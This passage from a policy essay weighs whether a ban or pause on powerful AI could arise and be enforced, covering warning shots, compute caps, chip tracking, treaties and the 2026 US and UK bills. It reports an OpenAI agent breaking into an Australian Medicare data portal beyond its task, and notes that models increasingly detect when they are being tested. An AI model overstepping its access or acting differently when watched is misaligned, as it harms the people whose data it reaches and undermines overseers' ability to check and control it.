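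Fast automation would add to public support for a ban, but it would also bring society closer to a point of no return. Cappelen and colleagues are unsure which effect would matter more.

### Risk that builds up slowly

Some dangers might never produce a clear warning. Vredenburgh draws on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, which strike suddenly, and accumulative risks, which build up as a system grows fragile. In Vredenburgh's example, banks held less and less cash in reserve over decades of deregulation. As long as a bank in difficulty could borrow from others, its troubles didn't lead to stricter rules. By the time a shock could bring down the whole system, the reserves were already too low. AI could weaken political, economic and military systems in the same way.

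Risks that build up slowly also make careful reflection less likely to lead to a ban. Under the precautionary principle, which is influential in European regulation, decision-makers should avoid policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. But what the principle rules out can depend on whether they judge each step separately or all the steps together. Suppose that each of 100 new AI systems adds a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and that a government forbids any step with a risk above 1%. Every system would be allowed, but together they would create a risk of about 9.5%. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will consider the combined risk, given how they have handled climate change.

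Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a real political problem, but argue that a decision-maker who applied the principle properly would ban AI at some point. Such a person would take into account that this year's development makes next year's more likely, and would recognise that a steadily rising risk must eventually cross the limit, even if nobody can say exactly when. This is a good answer about what governments ought to do, but it doesn't give them a moment of alarm. Vredenburgh suggests monitoring how well society could withstand failures, as central banks do with stress tests. That might come closer to providing one, since a failed test would at least give politicians something definite to respond to.

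### The Medicare breach and the pace of automation

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), someone had asked the agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but didn't email the Australian government until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later.

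The breach clearly meets one of the three criteria, because OpenAI itself said its model had found the way in. But the breach was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications "minor". It also looked fixable, since the government could repair the portal and OpenAI could add safeguards.

The political response was still considerable. Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). In September, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (The Straits Times, 2026) said new laws might make it mandatory to report breaches. By November this was government policy, according to *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (The Express Tribune,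 2026). The government also planned a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that broke safety rules, refused independent checks or failed to report incidents quickly (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). It accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One was to consider criminal law reforms, which could include a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

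So a minor accident led Australia's government to plan serious regulation within about two months of learning about it. The plan aimed to make accidents rarer and AI companies more accountable, but not to stop AI from becoming more powerful. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, called for a ban without waiting for another warning shot. Mandatory reporting could still help campaigners for a ban, because they can't use a near-accident they never hear about.

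The shock that Sterri and Skjelbred hope for depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI. They think AI is arguably replacing workers already, but they note that businesses seem to have been quite slow to use it, even though the best models can partly substitute for people in much knowledge work. They conclude that speeding up automation may be the right strategy for a considerable time. Unless adoption speeds up, job losses are likely to come gradually, and workers may not see them as a shared crisis. A graduate who gets no job offers, for example, may not know whether AI is the reason, whereas workers at a factory that closes have a common grievance and someone to blame.

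## Could a ban be enforced, and how do current pause and ban proposals fare?

If an accident or mass unemployment did persuade governments to ban dangerously powerful AI, they would still have to enforce the ban. Cappelen and colleagues don't list enforcement among their three challenges, but it would be difficult because, on their account, a ban must hold for thousands of years, under governments that don't exist yet and with computers far better than today's.

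### Where to draw the line

Cappelen and colleagues consider three bans of increasing scope. Governments could keep today's fairly powerful systems and forbid research into stronger ones, such as AGI. They could forbid all machine learning, on the theory that the danger lies in the optimisation algorithms behind it. Or they could forbid artificial computation, for example by outlawing programming languages.

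A ban on AI above a certain level would give up the least, but Cappelen and colleagues worry that the line would be fuzzy. A system can surpass experts in mathematics and lag behind them elsewhere, so no single scale shows how close it is to the limit. A company could also approach the line in small, arguably legal steps. Testing wouldn't settle whether a system had crossed it. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

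A ban on machine learning would take away spam filters, machine translation and some of the best weather forecasts, and its scope would still be unclear. Fitting a line to data is a simple form of machine learning, so lawmakers would have to decide how much of statistics to forbid. Researchers might also turn to methods the law didn't cover. A ban on programming would be easier to define, but it would shut down banks, hospitals and telephone networks. The more a ban takes away, the more a country gains by breaking it, so a ban broad enough to define easily would probably be harder to keep than a narrower one.

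### Treaties and taboos

Cappelen and colleagues suggest three means of enforcement: treaties like those on chemical weapons, taboos like those on human cloning and eugenics, and control of the specialised chips that developers need to train large models.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Almost every country has joined, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons, including sarin in a 2017 attack that killed more than 80 people. The convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used this power.

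The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has a similar record. It has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without signing it, and North Korea built them after leaving. A weapons treaty can do a lot of good despite a few failures, but a single failure of a treaty on extremely powerful AI could produce a system that destroys humanity.

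The taboo on human cloning has held better. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since. But a cloned baby offers no military advantage and little profit, so few people have had a strong reason to try. The taboo also hasn't stopped the underlying science. Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. Later that year, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, breaking a related taboo.

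These precedents are also very young compared with how long a cultural plateau would have to last. A ban with a 1% chance of collapse each year has a 61% chance of lasting 50 years, a 37% chance of lasting 100 and a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000. The chemical weapons treaty has lasted 29 years, but a treaty with that same yearly risk would have about a 75% chance of lasting as long. Its survival is therefore very weak evidence on whether any treaty can last as long as a plateau requires.

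The yearly risk could fall if people came to regard building powerful AI as unthinkable. It could also rise, because better algorithms would make the forbidden systems easier to build.

### Why a cap on computing power weakens

The most detailed proposal for a global halt is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence. Because the line between safe and dangerous AI is fuzzy, their draft limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, which inspectors can count.

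Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. That is about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, released in 2025. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and anything smaller would need neither. People could keep using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their theoretical speed, they would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so cheating with a small hidden cluster would be very slow.

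Improvements in algorithms are a problem for the treaty. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. The table shows what would happen if this trend continued after the treaty took effect.

| Years after the treaty starts | FLOP needed to match a 10²⁴ FLOP model from the start | Time needed on 16 H100s at half speed |
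|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 16 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 54 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 6 days |

After a little over four years, anyone could train such a model without permission. The largest legal models would also keep getting stronger. After five years, a 10²⁴ FLOP model would be as capable as one trained with 240 times as much computation at the start.

Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

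For these reasons, their treaty would restrict research as well as computing power. It would forbid work that advances general-purpose AI or makes compliance harder to verify, but allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Training runs large enough to need approval could use only methods from an official list.

### Finding forbidden research

Research is much harder to detect than large-scale training. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft treaty would let anyone own up to 16 H100s' worth of computing power without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small.

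Inspectors would have some advantages, though. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which are useful. Few people can advance the most powerful AI, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands. Scher lists 28 ways to check on them, including interviews, software that reviews companies' code, and sting operations. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably work best for detecting secret projects. Governments could offer asylum to informants' families or pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10–30% of the penalties it collects.

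Making the research a crime would also deter most people. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though the paper calls this speculative. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, a model that anyone could otherwise train without permission after about four years would take about 42 years at 10% of the earlier effort and about 420 years at 1%. Progress might slow less than this if the people who carried on were unusually able. Even at 1%, the restrictions would delay such a model by centuries at most, which is plenty for a pause but too little for a cultural plateau.

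Automation could undo much of this, because once AI systems can do AI research, a secret project needs computers but few human experts. That leaves fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easy it would be to verify research restrictions.

### Keeping track of chips

Chips are the most promising thing to control because they are expensive and very few companies can make the best ones. Cappelen and colleagues mention proposals to monitor how buyers use chips, and a more radical proposal to ban making any chip that could help train a sufficiently powerful model. Under the draft treaty, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and check whether their owners were training new models or only running old ones.

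American export controls, which are meant to keep advanced chips out of China, already test part of this idea. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that the company's advanced chips were reaching China this way. Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026) but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. If so, chips can be smuggled even when their maker obeys the law. Lawmakers also worry that Chinese companies obtain chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia or use them remotely (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate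 scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

Smuggling doesn't prove that a treaty would fail, because export controls are imposed against the Chinese government's wishes, whereas a treaty would require its help. But an unknown number of chips would already be unaccounted for when inspections began. Chips can also be used remotely, so inspectors could know where a chip is without knowing who is using it or what for. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have physical access to chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring devices.

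### Who would enforce the treaty?

The United States and China would lead the draft treaty's governing council, and each would have a veto. If a country broke the rules or refused to join, members could try diplomacy and sanctions, then escalate to other ways of disrupting its AI work. Those could presumably include sabotage or military force, which would be risky against a nuclear power.

The veto is also a weakness. The council must approve short-notice inspections and can act only by consensus, so either superpower could apparently block an inspection of its own data centres. Its rival would then have to rely on spies and satellites, which the draft explicitly allows. Either country could also block a lasting cut to the computing cap, although the head of the treaty's technical body could lower it for 30 days in an emergency.

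Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the political will for such a treaty. They propose to build up to it in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures, as past arms control agreements have done. A staged approach is easier to begin, but with every year of delay, more chips spread around the world and the algorithms that a later treaty would have to contain improve.

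### The American and British bills

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence more broadly than the word suggests, covering AI that matches human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, AI that could easily be modified to do so, and AI capable of disempowering humanity. Depending on how broad the range of tasks has to be, a court could find that some existing models already qualify, and a new cabinet-level agency would then have to supervise their destruction.

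The bill would also pause development of "advanced" AI until this agency was running and had set rules for safe development. Anyone who tried to get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls.

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI drafted an *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* before the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in Parliament on 8 September. ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence by its ability to overpower or evade the British state. To prevent steps towards such a system, it would also require developers to avoid materially improving a model's ability to hack computers, manipulate people into harmful acts, acquire money or develop dangerous technologies. That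 still leaves a fuzzy line, now between useful and dangerous abilities, because a model that gets better at finding security flaws for defenders has probably also become a better hacker.

ControlAI's draft would ban automated AI research. Large suppliers of computing power would have to keep records of their customers, and inspectors could enter business premises and test the models there. Individuals who developed superintelligence could go to prison for life, and companies could face penalties of up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. But the draft would not punish work done wholly outside the United Kingdom, and it would require ministers to plan for the possibility that someone abroad builds a superintelligence.

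Neither bill looked likely to pass. The American bill conflicted with the Trump administration's support for AI development, and British bills without government backing very rarely become law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (*Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers urged the prime minister to support Sobel's bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, though it was exploring narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

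| Proposal | Scope | Duration | Verification | Main challenge left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence, worldwide | Until development is safe, possibly decades | Chip tracking, inspections, whistleblowers, intelligence | Persuading the US and China to join, and finding secret data centres |
| American bill (Sanders and Casar) | AI at or above human level, plus a pause on advanced AI | Permanent ban; pause until a regulator sets rules | A federal agency monitors leading systems | Developers abroad can continue |
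| British bill (ControlAI's draft) | AI that could overpower the state, and steps towards it, in the UK | No end date | Customer records and inspections | Developers abroad can continue |

A later legislature can repeal even a law with no end date. If Britain held an election every five years, a ban would have to survive 200 elections to last a millennium. To have an even chance of lasting that long, its chance of repeal after each election would have to be below about 0.35%.

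National bans also do little directly if rivals carry on. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause. If the new American agency took a year to write its rules, the United States could lose its lead before the pause ended. Even a ban by both countries might delay superintelligence by only a couple of years unless they enforced it elsewhere. A British ban would delay it even less, because most leading companies are based in other countries.

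These laws could still make a later treaty easier. A country that joined the draft treaty would need domestic laws against the forbidden work, and these bills show what such laws might look like. A ban on automated AI research could be especially useful, because Scher expects verification to get harder once AI systems can replace human researchers. In a trust dilemma, a country that restrains itself first might persuade its rival to follow, though it risks the rival not doing so.

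### A pause instead of a permanent ban

The draft treaty would end when AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous to develop, so it wouldn't have to last a thousand years. With a 1% yearly chance of collapse, a 30-year pause has a 74% chance of lasting the full 30 years. But if people build extremely powerful AI after the pause, alignment or oversight still has to work for humanity to survive.

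Sterri and Skjelbred count pauses like this as bans. Cappelen and colleagues define a ban more strictly, so people who disagree about the prospects for "a ban" may mean different things by the word. Sterri and Skjelbred would much prefer reliable alignment or oversight to a blanket ban on powerful AI.

A pause could reduce the danger as much as a permanent ban if it were easier to achieve. The cultural plateau fan gives a permanent ban a 30% chance, which lowers P(doom) from 68.4% to about 48%. A long enough pause with a 60% chance of happening would lower P(doom) to the same level if it halved the chance that alignment and oversight both fail, from 72% to 36%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the trade-off. A pessimist who thinks no amount of research will make powerful AI safe gains nothing lasting from a pause and should want a permanent ban, even though one is unlikely.

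Someone would also have to decide when the pause could end. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment researchers have had several years of success and experts agree that their methods work. But they also expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems more advanced than the treaty would allow. Researchers could therefore succeed consistently on weaker models and still be wrong about the first stronger one. Waiting is also risky, because a secret project might build a more powerful system first, and governments that feared this might abandon the treaty early.

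How dangerous it would be to end a pause depends on what the pause covers. Sterri and Skjelbred warn against banning only the deployment of AI, because investors could pay for stronger systems in the meantime and release them suddenly when the ban ended. A halt to research avoids that build-up. But the draft treaty would let companies keep large data centres to run existing models, and if the restrictions ended all at once, companies could use the same chips to train much more powerful ones. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt, including a globally monitored development project, which could prevent such a rush if governments kept control of the chips.
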